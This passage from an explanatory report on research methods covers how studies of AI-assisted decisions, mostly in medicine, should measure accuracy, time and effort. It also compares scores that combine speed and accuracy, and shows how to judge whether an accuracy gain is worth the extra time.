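where h is the accuracy of each person and m is the accuracy of the AI. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. For the invented X-ray reader from earlier, with h = 0.80 and m = 0.88, this gives 0.704 + 0.077 + 0.141, or about 92%, which is better than the AI alone.

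People and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard, so the gain is smaller in practice. Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They took answers that people had given without AI, paired them up in every possible way, and applied the rule. They then compared the results with the accuracy of people who saw the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

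The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, which were about a third of the total. The table applies the researchers' averages to 100 cases.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Right after seeing advice | Right after a tiebreak |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong: 13 | 10 | 6 |

People who saw the advice after answering mostly kept their first answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but it also meant they didn't use most of its good advice. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with the AI much more often when it was right, but they also repeated more of its mistakes.

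The rule needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases take 122 to 149 human judgements. If a third of cases need a tiebreak and accuracy rises by 4.45 points, each additional correct decision takes about seven extra judgements. The first person also gets no help from the AI, so they don't get the time savings that concurrent reading can bring. But where two people already judge every case, as in many breast screening programmes, the same rule would reduce the number of judgements.

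The rule's accuracy depends heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. In the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare people's skill, the rule was 6 to 17 points more accurate than advice when the tiebreaker came from the best third, depending on the first person's skill. It was 1 to 3 points less accurate when the tiebreaker came from the worst third. The researchers therefore suggest keeping senior experts for the tiebreaks, which would also limit how many cases those experts have to see.

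The rule is a poor choice when people are bad at the task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a tiebreak was little better than chance. The rule is also riskier when the AI's mistakes are especially harmful, because on the cases the AI got wrong, the rule was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who saw the advice.

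## Recording time and effort in a study

The same tool can look faster or slower depending on when researchers start timing, which answers they leave out and what order people do the tasks in.

### When the clock starts and stops

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) timed six radiologists reading ultrasound images from 258 women. The radiologists first worked alone. Two weeks later they read the same images with software that drew a box around the suspicious spot and scored how likely it was to be cancer. The clock started when a case appeared and stopped when the radiologist submitted a decision and a score. The reported median time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with the software.

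The recorded time did not include scanning the patient, comparing the images with a mammogram or writing the report. Kwon and colleagues say an examination with those steps usually takes 10 to 15 minutes, so a saving of 3 seconds is at most half a percent of the total. The recorded time included drawing a box around the spot. With AI, the box was already there and the radiologists only had to adjust it, so part of the saving may have come from less drawing.

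Leaving out the time spent writing reports would matter more for a tool that drafts reports, or in a hospital where doctors have to explain in writing why they overruled the AI. The recorded time should include every step that the AI could change.

Completion time includes waiting for the AI. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the researchers showed stored answers from a language model instead of live ones, to avoid delays and failed requests. This suited their question of how often people decline to answer, but in a study of completion time it would hide a delay that real users face. Since models differ in speed and change often, it is best to count the wait but also record it separately, so that readers can work out how long the task would take with a faster model.

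It also matters who records the time. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight doctors to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The doctors had the health record for every patient, and for half the patients they also had a summary written by GPT-4o. They noted their own start and end times, which is accurate enough for a task of about ten minutes but would be useless for one that takes six seconds.

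### Time caps and dropped answers

Verma and colleagues' questionnaire closed automatically after 30 minutes per patient. The doctors averaged about 10 minutes, so the cap probably affected few cases, if any. A shorter cap can change a study's result. As an invented example, suppose five cases take 10, 12, 15, 25 and 40 minutes without AI, and 12, 14, 17, 22 and 28 minutes with it.

| | Average without AI | Average with AI |
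|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Cases stopped at 30 minutes | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| Cases over 30 minutes left out | 15.5 | 18.6 |

In this example, AI saves almost two minutes per case by shortening the hardest one. With a 30-minute cap, the saving disappears. If the researchers leave out the longest case, AI appears to add three minutes. It is better to treat a capped time as "at least 30 minutes", using the statistics that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Researchers should at least report how many cases reached the cap in each condition.

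Researchers also leave out answers that look careless. Swaroop and colleagues removed people who spent less than 3 seconds on at least three puzzles, and people who took far longer on one puzzle than on the others, which suggested they had been distracted. This affected only 4 people in their first experiment and 12 in the second.

Removing individual answers is riskier, since some are quick because the case is easy. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. The odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it, was 1.23. It rose to 1.33 when the researchers left out unaided answers that took less than 3 seconds, almost a fifth of the unaided total. Most of this increase is probably artificial. The quick answers were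 disproportionately on easy X-rays, so removing them made the unaided students look worse, while the easy X-rays stayed in the results for AI.

### Practice and remembered cases

People get faster at a task as they repeat it. In Verma and colleagues' study, the doctors averaged 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last. That drop is more than four times the average of 0.85 minutes saved by the AI summaries, which could be due to chance. The doctors alternated between working with and without the summaries, and the researchers used eight different orders of patients, so practice should have helped both conditions about equally. If every doctor had started with the four unaided patients, practice alone would have made the summaries seem to save about two extra minutes.

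Ley-Zaporozhan, Shoushtari and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, measured the effect of practice. Five people checked 206 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, then checked them again four weeks later, both times without an aid. On average, they took 67 seconds per X-ray the first time and 46 the second, but were no more accurate.

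After the second reading, the readers saw a software-sharpened version of each X-ray and spent another 32 seconds on it. Compared with the first reading, the sharpened image seemed to add only 12 seconds, because practice had made the second reading 20 seconds faster than the first.

This weakens a common defence of studies in which the aided reading always comes second. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study of mammograms with this design, argued that remembering an image doesn't necessarily make a reader more accurate. That may be true, but the reader can still become faster. Kwon and colleagues also had every radiologist work unaided first, so some of the time saved was probably due to practice.

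*The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024) used the same order with a much shorter gap. Six trainee radiologists diagnosed 40 patients from scans, first alone and then with GPT-4. The second session came 0 to 18 days after the first, so some trainees saw the same scans twice in one day. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 75.4% of readings without GPT-4 and 78.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't compare times, because the trainees probably remembered the cases. The accuracy figures have the same weakness, since a second look can correct a mistake without AI.

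Siepmann and colleagues could have separated the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of reading order by counterbalancing, with half the trainees using GPT-4 first. Suppose a scan takes 60 seconds to read without GPT-4, GPT-4 adds 10 seconds, and a second reading is always 15 seconds faster than a first. If every trainee uses GPT-4 on the second reading, that reading takes 55 seconds, and GPT-4 appears to save 5 seconds. If half the trainees use it first, readings average 62.5 seconds with GPT-4 and 52.5 seconds without it, which correctly shows that GPT-4 adds 10 seconds.

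| | First reading | Second reading | Apparent effect of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone first | 60 seconds, alone | 55 seconds, with GPT-4 | Saves 5 seconds |
| GPT-4 first | 70 seconds, with GPT-4 | 45 seconds, alone | Adds 25 seconds |

Neither group gives the right answer, but the average of the two is 10 added seconds, which is correct.

Counterbalancing works only if the second reading is faster by the same amount in both groups. That might not hold if trainees who used GPT-4 first still remember its suggestions when they read the scan alone. A washout period, a gap long enough for people to forget the cases, makes this less likely. Baltay and colleagues used both a random order and a 28-day washout, and found no sign that one session affected the other in this way. A drawback of the long gap was that 17 of the 68 enrolled students missed the second session.

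Researchers can also avoid the problem by never showing anyone the same case twice. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 15 readers each worked on nine different cases, three alone and three with each of two AI systems, in a random order. This design compares different people on the same case, so it needs more readers to average out differences in skill.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) describes several designs that Agarwal and colleagues combined in their study of chest X-rays. In one, 159 radiologists read separate sets of cases with and without AI. In another, 33 radiologists read every case under every condition, in separate sessions. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI's estimates, then reviewed them again with the estimates. Martin notes that this comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect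 of seeing a case twice.

### Incentives and choice

Payment can change how much time AI seems to save. If participants get a fixed fee and can leave when they finish, agreeing with the AI is the easiest way to leave early. Time savings and overreliance may then be greater in the study than in a hospital. Swaroop and colleagues reduced this incentive by giving everyone the same amount of working time, so participants who answered quickly just moved on to the next puzzle.

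Time comparisons can also mislead when people choose how much to use the AI. Verma and colleagues report that doctors finished sooner when they answered more questions from the summary alone. But the researchers randomized only access to the summary, so doctors may have relied on it most when the patient's history was simple and gone back to the full record when something looked wrong. The randomized comparison, which showed no clear time saving, is better evidence of the summaries' effect.

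### Averages of uneven times

A few decisions take much longer than most, so the average time can be far above the typical time. In Kwon and colleagues' study, the average fell from 28.0 seconds to 9.5, much more than the median did.

For five of the six radiologists, AI changed the median reading time by less than a second. The sixth radiologist's median fell from 9 seconds to 3, and a quarter of this radiologist's unaided readings had taken 40 seconds or more. These long readings probably account for much of the fall in the average.

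The individual results also contradict the reported overall median of 6 seconds. They imply that at least 58% of all unaided readings took 5.7 seconds or less, so the true median must be lower. AI saved a typical radiologist in this study about half a second.

Researchers often analyse the logarithm of each time, which reduces the influence of extremely long cases and measures change in percentages. In the earlier example of five cases, the average is 1.8 minutes shorter with AI, the median is 2 minutes longer, and the average based on logarithms is almost the same (17.8 minutes without AI and 17.7 with it). All three are correct, but they serve different purposes. To plan staffing, a hospital needs the ordinary average, because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the total time. The median describes a typical case.

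A mixed-effects model, like the one in the GPT-4 management trial, can separate AI's effect from differences between people and cases. With logarithms, it might be

log(time) = baseline + b × AI + c × position + person + case + chance

where AI is 1 with the tool and 0 without it, and position is 1 for the first case, 2 for the second and so on. If b is 0.08, AI makes a decision about 8% longer, since e^0.08 is 1.083. The person and case terms stop the model from treating 64 answers from eight doctors as if they came from 64 different doctors. Some models also let the effect of AI vary from person to person.

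### When no clear difference is not equal speed

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of lung scans, found that second reading (AI-after) added 77.5 seconds per case, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.132). But the corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23 seconds saved to 178 seconds added, so a delay of two or three minutes is possible.

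The same applies to the health-record study. A rough calculation from its averages gives a range from 2.8 minutes saved to 1.1 minutes lost per patient.

To show that two conditions are equally fast, researchers should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If Verma and colleagues had chosen a margin of one minute, they would have needed about four times as many cases, even if the measured difference had been exactly zero.

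An unclear difference in time is even weaker evidence about effort. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment that made people less willing to follow AI advice. Response times didn't change significantly, which the author took as evidence that effort hadn't changed either. But people can think harder without taking longer, and the lack of a significant difference in time could itself be due to chance.

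### Separating AI from extra time

The cleanest way to separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra time is to use three groups. One works alone at its own pace, one works with AI, and one works alone for as long as the AI group does. Any advantage of the AI group over the third group comes from the AI.

Adding an equal-time group might not take many more participants. In the GPT-4 management trial, doctors with the chatbot scored 5.4 points higher after adjustment for time. If that estimate is right, a third group of about 46 doctors, the same size as the other two, would have given the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. The harder part is making sure the equal-time group uses its extra minutes to think, because people who have already decided may just wait.

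Alternatively, researchers can randomly assign people to several deadlines, with and without AI, and compare the two speed–accuracy curves.

No published study of AI advice seems to have given an unaided group the same added time as the aided group. Swaroop and colleagues came close in their first experiment without timers, where people working alone happened to take about as long as people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice, but scored 17 points lower.

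Their second experiment tested unaided people with and without timers, which gives two points on the unaided curve. People with timers and AI-after scored 10 points higher than the unaided group without timers, even though the unaided group took half a minute longer, so extra time can't explain the gain. But the timers only encouraged people to hurry and didn't set how long they took.

Other studies contain parts of the right design. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), some people saw an AI's prediction and had either 10 or 25 seconds for each decision. The limit stayed the same for five consecutive decisions, because switching quickly between limits could have affected accuracy. Testing people without AI at the same two limits would allow a comparison of the curves with and without AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged tissue images with and without time pressure, both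 alone and with AI. The unaided round always came first, however, so practice could have affected the comparison.

### More steps and better answers

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), each participant decided how much evidence to collect. Participants steered a ship on a screen with six others, one of which was either hunting or shadowing them. Each time a participant moved, the other ships moved too. After 5 to 35 steps, participants had to say which ship was hostile and what it was doing.

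The 126 participants did 8 rounds alone, 16 with an automated aid and 2 more alone. From the sixth step, the aid highlighted the ship that looked most hostile. The aid was 87% accurate overall.

People who took more steps were more accurate, with the aid (a correlation of 0.37) and without it (0.33). This is consistent with a speed–accuracy curve but doesn't measure one, because participants chose how many steps to take. More careful people may have taken more steps and also watched the ships more closely. With the aid, part of the correlation could also arise because the aid became more accurate as it collected more moves. Randomly assigning people to stop after 10, 20 or 30 steps would show how much the steps themselves help.

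The aid also appears to have shifted the curve. People were more accurate with it and took 15.9 steps on average, compared with 20.0 without it. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers removed the aid, accuracy fell below its level in the first 8 rounds. Returning to the unaided task at the end is a useful check when researchers can't randomize the order, although two rounds per person is a small sample.

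### Measuring effort

Researchers can also measure effort by counting the facts people look up, the pages they open or the questions they ask a chatbot, much as Payne and colleagues counted mental steps in their simulations. These counts don't depend on people's memory or honesty, but they treat an easy step and a hard one as equal, so it helps to time each step too. Patton and colleagues gave half the participants a sentence explaining why the aid had picked a ship. Those participants paused for 2.3 seconds on the step when the explanation first appeared, compared with 1.7 on the step before, which suggests that they read it, but the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

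The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate six things, usually from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort and frustration. On the performance question, a high rating means a poor result. In the simple version, the score is the average of the six ratings. In the original version, people also compare the six items in pairs and say which of each pair contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5, so the weights from the 15 comparisons add up to 15.

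| | Mental | Physical | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 70 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 35 |
| Weight | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With these invented ratings, the simple score is 45 and the weighted score is 58, so researchers need to say which version they used. They should also report the six ratings separately, because an AI tool could lower the total by making people feel less rushed or more successful, even if they have to think just as hard.

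Workload ratings can't replace measured time. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, people reported less effort with AI but took about as long as without it. All eight doctors in the health-record study said they were likely to use the summaries, and seven said the summaries would save them time, but the measured saving was small and uncertain.

In a verbal protocol, people say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers sort the statements into types, such as comparing two options or questioning the advice. This can show whether someone checked the AI's reasoning or agreed without checking, which task times and ratings can't show. Talking slows people down and may change how they think, so researchers should use separate participants for the verbal protocol and the timed comparison. Sorting the statements also takes a lot of work, which limits the number of participants.

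A study that measured only accuracy and time, however, could conclude that a tool did nothing when it had made the work easier.

### What a study should report

For accuracy and time to be comparable, both should come from the same people and the same cases. A full report would include:

- Accuracy for people alone, people with AI and the AI alone, with the number of each type of error.
- The events that started and stopped the clock, and the time spent waiting for the AI.
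- The average and median time in each condition, and the spread of times.
- A confidence interval for the difference in accuracy and for the difference in time.
- The number of capped times and excluded answers in each condition, and the results with those answers put back.
- The order of the conditions, the gap between them, and whether anyone saw a case twice.
- What participants earned, and whether they gained anything by finishing early.
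- At least one measure of effort.

Researchers should also publish each person's accuracy and time in each condition, without names. The average gain in accuracy and the average delay may come from different people, just as they may come from different experiments in an average across studies.

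## Scores that combine speed and accuracy

When people with AI are slower but more accurate, a study can report both time and accuracy in full and still leave readers unsure which condition did better. A single score that combines the two is easier to compare and test, and psychologists have devised several formulas for one. Each formula implies a relative weight for speed and accuracy, which researchers rarely state.

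### Four common scores

The table shows four scores for an invented person who averages 600 milliseconds per answer and gets 10% of the answers wrong.

| Score | Formula | This person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency score (IES) | average time of correct answers ÷ proportion correct | 600 ÷ 0.9 = 667 ms |
| Rate correct score (RCS) | proportion correct ÷ average time of all answers | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 s = 1.5 correct answers per second |
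| Linear integrated speed–accuracy score (LISAS) | average time of correct answers + proportion wrong × (SD of times ÷ SD of errors) | 600 + 0.1 × (150 ÷ 0.3) = 650 ms |
| Balanced integration score (BIS) | z(proportion correct) − z(average time of correct answers) | −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5 |

Lower is better for IES and LISAS, and higher is better for RCS and BIS. The RCS value is calculated as if wrong answers take as long as right ones. In LISAS, the standard deviations (SD) measure how much the person's individual answers vary. Here the SD is 150 milliseconds for times and 0.3 for errors, with each answer counted as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. In BIS, z is the number of standard deviations above the study's average. This person is one standard deviation faster than average and half a standard deviation less accurate.

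The IES is the oldest of the four and still in wide use. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, traced its history and found a chain of misreadings. Researchers usually cite a 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby as the source, as 19 papers did in 2023, but the chapter doesn't contain the formula. Townsend and Ashby did use it in a 1983 book, but only to illustrate a point about visual search. Other psychologists first applied it to their own data in 1989, and Christie named it in a 1995 master's thesis.

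Woltz and Was proposed the RCS in 2006, and Thorne independently proposed the same formula that year under the name "throughput". It is almost the reciprocal of the IES, so the two scores trade accuracy against time at nearly the same rate. A slower condition gets a better score only if accuracy rises by a larger percentage than time does.

The invented X-ray reader from earlier gets 80% of X-rays right, taking 45 seconds on each. Going from 80% to 85% is a 6.25% increase in accuracy, so the score stays the same if time also rises by 6.25%, or just under 3 seconds. That allows 56 seconds for each extra correct reading, which is the reader's current time per correct reading (45 ÷ 0.80). Reaching 85% actually takes 65 seconds per X-ray. The added 20 seconds amount to 400 seconds for each extra correct reading, so the slower reading gets a much worse score. The 56-second figure follows from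 the formula, not from anyone's judgment of what a correct reading is worth.

The next table shows two of the scores for the reader's unaided speed–accuracy curve. The BIS column treats the five rows as the whole study.

| Seconds per X-ray | Accuracy | Correct per minute (RCS) | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6.00 | −0.34 |
| 25 | 70% | 1.68 | 0.34 |
| 45 | 80% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| 65 | 85% | 0.78 | 0.06 |
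| 85 | 87.5% | 0.62 | −0.41 |

All five rows describe one person with the same skill, so a score that cancelled out the trade-off would be the same in each. But RCS is highest when the reader guesses after 5 seconds. BIS varies much less, but it still changes because it gives every point of accuracy the same value in seconds, while on the curve each extra point takes longer to gain than the last.

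In BIS, the number of seconds that offset one point of accuracy also depends on the participants and other conditions in the study. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for average accuracy and 20 seconds for average time, so that one point offsets 2 seconds. A tool that adds 5 points and 20 seconds then lowers the score. If the researchers add a much slower condition and the standard deviation of time rises to 50 seconds, one point offsets 5 seconds and the same tool raises the score. For the same reason, BIS values from different studies aren't comparable.

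### Testing the scores on simulated people

Researchers often use these scores to try to remove the effect of caution, so that only differences in skill or difficulty remain. They test whether this works by simulating people with the diffusion model, where they can change only the distance between the boundaries (caution) or only the drift (the quality of the evidence).

In *Same same but different*, Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022) simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 20 people who made 1,000 decisions in each of two conditions. The table shows how often the two conditions differed significantly.

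| Measure | Only caution differed | Only the evidence differed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 87.8% |
| LISAS | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| BIS | 6.7% | 96.4% |

A score unaffected by caution would show a difference by chance in about 5% of experiments in the first column. BIS came close to this rate, while LISAS was no better than average time. Both scores detected real differences in the evidence more often than time or accuracy alone.

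LISAS and BIS are similar but use different standard deviations. LISAS uses the variation among one person's individual answers, while BIS uses the variation among the averages for each person in each condition. In the simulation, the more cautious condition was 23 milliseconds slower and had about two percentage points fewer errors. LISAS weighted the difference in errors so lightly that the cautious condition still scored 16 milliseconds worse. When Liesefeld and Janczyk put the BIS standard deviations into the LISAS formula, the gap shrank to 1 millisecond.

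The IES does badly on the same kind of test. Liesefeld and colleagues report that it mostly follows average time unless people are in a great hurry, because accuracy usually varies by a smaller percentage than time does. Dividing a time by an accuracy of 0.95 raises it by only about 5%. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* (2016) reports the same pattern in real data from a study of how well people judge quantities. More accurate participants tended to be slower, and an efficiency score combining speed and accuracy correlated highly with average time but not with accuracy.

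Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. LISAS and BIS cancelled the trade-off when he made the changes in speed and accuracy balance exactly, but when he used the diffusion model instead, changes in caution affected all the scores. He had calculated BIS with the wrong standard deviation. In *Correction*, published later that year, he recalculated it and kept his conclusion, because even the corrected BIS showed a significant effect of caution in all 40 diffusion-model datasets in his second study.

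Liesefeld and Janczyk object that his simulated people were unrealistically alike. In real experiments, someone who is fast in one condition tends to be fast in the others, but in his data the correlation between conditions was close to zero. This matters because BIS uses the variation between people to weight speed against accuracy. In their reanalysis, BIS still reduced the effect of caution more than the other scores did, but did not remove it.

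Vandierendonck created LISAS, and Liesefeld and Janczyk developed BIS, so each side was also testing its own score. The evidence favours BIS for comparing two conditions that aren't far apart on the curve. It is weaker for three or more conditions, where the bend in the curve matters more. Liesefeld and Janczyk recommend BIS only tentatively, and only for comparing two conditions.

The simulations also involved decisions of about half a second to a second, with many answers per person. In a study with five yes-or-no cases per person, each person's accuracy can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Chance alone would then make accuracy vary widely between people, so each point of accuracy would count for less in BIS.

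Vandierendonck instead suggests mixing the conditions in random order, so that people can't settle into a different level of caution for each. Liesefeld and Janczyk reply that people may still give up sooner on cases that look hard. Mixing is even less likely to work with AI advice, because people can see whether a case comes with advice and respond differently when it does, as some participants did in the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

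### Correct decisions per minute

The choice of score can change which kind of AI help looks best. The next table uses the time-pressure results from Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, in which participants chose medicines for sick aliens. The last three columns are calculated from the published results.

| | Accuracy | Seconds | Correct per minute | Correct minus wrong, per minute | BIS (rough) |
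|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59% | 41 | 0.86 | 0.26 | −0.5 |
| AI-before | 72% | 39 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| AI-after | 75% | 56 | 0.80 | 0.54 | −0.2 |

AI-after has the highest accuracy but the fewest correct decisions per minute. Compared with no AI, it takes 15 seconds longer per decision and is 16 percentage points more accurate, which is about 94 extra seconds for each extra correct decision. People without AI need only 69 seconds for each correct decision, so AI-after's rate is lower. If each wrong decision cancels out a correct one, AI-after scores higher than no AI, as it does on BIS. AI-before scores highest on all three measures.

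These figures are approximate. Because of the half marks, "correct per minute" means marks per minute. The times cover all answers, which suits the RCS, but the IES needs the times of correct answers only. The rates also come from group averages, so they can differ from the average of individual rates. For example, if one person gets 60% right at 20 seconds per answer and another gets 90% right at 80 seconds, their individual rates average 1.24 correct answers per minute, but dividing their average accuracy by their average time gives 0.90.

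AI-after may have come last by chance. Based on the published standard errors, the gap between 0.86 and 0.80 correct answers per minute is only about half its standard error, while the 16-point gain in accuracy is more than three times its standard error. The combined score therefore shows an uncertain loss where accuracy alone shows a clear gain. In the second experiment, which also used timers, the order was reversed, with 0.70 correct answers per minute for no AI and 0.83 for AI-after.

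Marks per minute was a sensible goal for the participants because they had a fixed amount of working time, a wrong medicine earned nothing, and the top scorer in each condition won a bonus. At these rates, a participant would earn 4.3 marks in a five-minute shift without AI, 5.5 with AI-before and 4.0 with AI-after. In a hospital, a wrong medicine can be much worse than a patient not yet seen, so marks per minute would be a poor guide.

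### The capacity coefficient

Average times can hide the fact that a tool speeds up some decisions and slows down others. The capacity coefficient compares the whole range of response times with and without an aid:

C(t) = ln F_unaided(t) / ln F_aided(t)

where F(t) is the share of answers that people have given by time t. Suppose people have given half of their answers within one second when working alone, and 70% of them with an aid. Then C is ln 0.5 / ln 0.7, or about 1.9, and the aid has made them more efficient at that point. If they have given only 40% of their answers with the aid, C is about 0.76, and the aid has slowed them down. A value of 1 means that the aid made no difference. Researchers calculate C for many values of t, so they can see whether an aid helps with quick decisions but not with slow ones.

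In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used the coefficient in two experiments with 36 students each. The students saw a shape and decided whether it was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Two of the four shapes were easy to classify and two were hard. In some trials, a cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than guessing.

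In the first experiment, each session used only one kind of help. Capacity was about 1 in most conditions, so even correct suggestions didn't clearly make the students more efficient. It fell below 1 when either aid gave a wrong suggestion about an easy shape. The curves suggested a benefit between 500 and 750 milliseconds, but Zhang and colleagues judged this by eye, not with a statistical test. They also excluded four students who were usually wrong when the better aid gave a wrong suggestion about a difficult shape. These students probably relied on the aid most, so the results may understate both the time it saves and the errors it causes.

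In the second experiment, trials with either aid and trials without one came in random order. Capacity was again about 1 when the suggestion was right and below 1 whenever it was wrong. Students were slightly slower with the better aid than without any aid, but more accurate on the difficult shapes. The capacity coefficient reflects only the slower responses, because it doesn't measure accuracy.

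*A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* (Hsieh, Fifić and Yang, 2020) explains that the standard coefficient, C, uses only the times of correct responses. This could make a harmful aid look good. Suppose people working alone get 90% right and give 60% of their correct answers within one second. With an aid, they get 65% right but give 80% of their correct answers within one second. C is then ln 0.6 / ln 0.8, or about 2.3, even though they make 3.5 times as many errors with the aid.

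Townsend and Altieri developed a version called the assessment function, A(t), which includes accuracy. It divides answers into correct and fast, correct and slow, wrong and fast, and wrong and slow, where "fast" means given by time t. For one person with and without an aid, the same idea would mean replacing F with the share of all answers that are both correct and fast. In the example, that share is 54% without the aid (0.9 × 0.6) and 52% with it (0.65 × 0.8). The ratio of the logarithms is 0.94, so the apparent benefit disappears.

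Hsieh and colleagues applied A(t) to pairs of people who decided together whether they had seen a faint target. The pairs were more efficient on both C(t) and A(t) than two people working independently would be. But only the correct-and-fast part of A(t) was related to how much more accurate the pairs were.

A third version leaves out time. *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams* (2023) multiplies the miss rates of the two partners working alone and subtracts the team's miss rate. A person who misses 20% of targets and a machine that misses 12% would both miss 2.4% of them if their misses were independent. A team that misses 8% scores 0.024 − 0.08 = −0.056, which counts as limited capacity, even though the team misses fewer targets than either partner alone. "Capacity" can therefore refer to speed, accuracy or both, so a paper needs to state which it measured.

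### When a single score is safe

A combined score is safest when people become both faster and more accurate, or both slower and less accurate. Any sensible formula then favours the same condition, and the score can detect a difference too small to show up clearly in either measure. Vandierendonck (2018), in *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching*, describes earlier simulations in which speed and accuracy changed in the same direction. LISAS showed a larger effect than either measure alone in 62% of samples, compared with 48% for RCS and 15% for IES. He also compared the three scores on 13 real experiments. He recommends avoiding RCS, which showed more strong effects that the separate measures didn't support, and using IES only when errors are rare. He advises against combining speed and accuracy when they move in opposite directions.

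A score is also safe to use if it trades speed against accuracy the way people want. Correct decisions per minute is a suitable score when time is fixed, cases are unlimited, and a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, but few medical decisions meet these conditions.

BIS can help show whether a tool shifted the speed–accuracy curve or only moved people along it. For very quick decisions with many answers per person, Liesefeld and Janczyk prefer fitting the diffusion model, because it estimates caution and the quality of the evidence separately. Neither method shows whether a tool is worth using, since a hospital might want a tool that only makes its radiologists more careful.

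Researchers should report accuracy and time separately when the two move in opposite directions, when some errors are much worse than others, or when they want other people to compare the results with another study's. If they also report a combined score, they should choose it before seeing the data. Liesefeld and colleagues point out that researchers often turn to a combined score after the separate results have failed to support their hypothesis, which gives them another chance to find a significant result by luck.

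Researchers should also state the exchange rate in ordinary units. In the X-ray example, they would say that the score values an extra correct reading at 56 seconds of a radiologist's time, so a hospital could judge whether that is anywhere near enough.

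## Deciding whether the gain is worth the time

Combined scores set the exchange rate between speed and accuracy by formula. A hospital that wants to choose its own rate needs two numbers: V, the value of a correct decision, and c, the cost of one second of the person's time. The best option is the one with the largest

V × accuracy − c × time

where accuracy is a proportion and time is in seconds per decision.

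Suppose option B is slower and more accurate than option A. B is better if its added accuracy is worth more than its added time:

V × added accuracy > c × added time

Dividing both sides by c and by the added accuracy gives

V ÷ c > added time ÷ added accuracy

The right-hand side is the break-even value. V ÷ c is the number of seconds that a correct decision is worth, so B is worth the extra time if V ÷ c is higher than the break-even value. A rough estimate of V ÷ c is enough if it shows which side of the break-even value it falls on.

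### The next best option

The table applies this to the time-pressure results from Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment with sick aliens. As before, a "correct decision" means one full mark.

| | Accuracy | Seconds | Break-even value against no AI | Break-even value against AI-before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59% | 41 | – | Dominated |
| AI-before | 72% | 39 | None: better on both | – |
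| AI-after | 75% | 56 | 94 seconds | 567 seconds |

When all three options are available, the relevant comparison for AI-after is with AI-before, because AI-before is more accurate than no AI and no slower. AI-after takes 17 seconds longer than AI-before and is 3 percentage points more accurate, so each extra correct decision takes 17 ÷ 0.03, or about 567, extra seconds. Compared with no AI, AI-after takes about 94 extra seconds per extra correct decision, as in the comparison of combined scores.

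The figure of 94 is misleading because AI-after's gain includes 13 points that people could have had from AI-before without spending more time. If a correct decision is worth 300 seconds, the value rule gives no AI a score of 136, AI-before 177 and AI-after 169. Someone who compared AI-after only with no AI would adopt it and be worse off than with AI-before. People can avoid this mistake by listing the options from fastest to slowest, removing any that another option dominates, and comparing each remaining option with the one before it.

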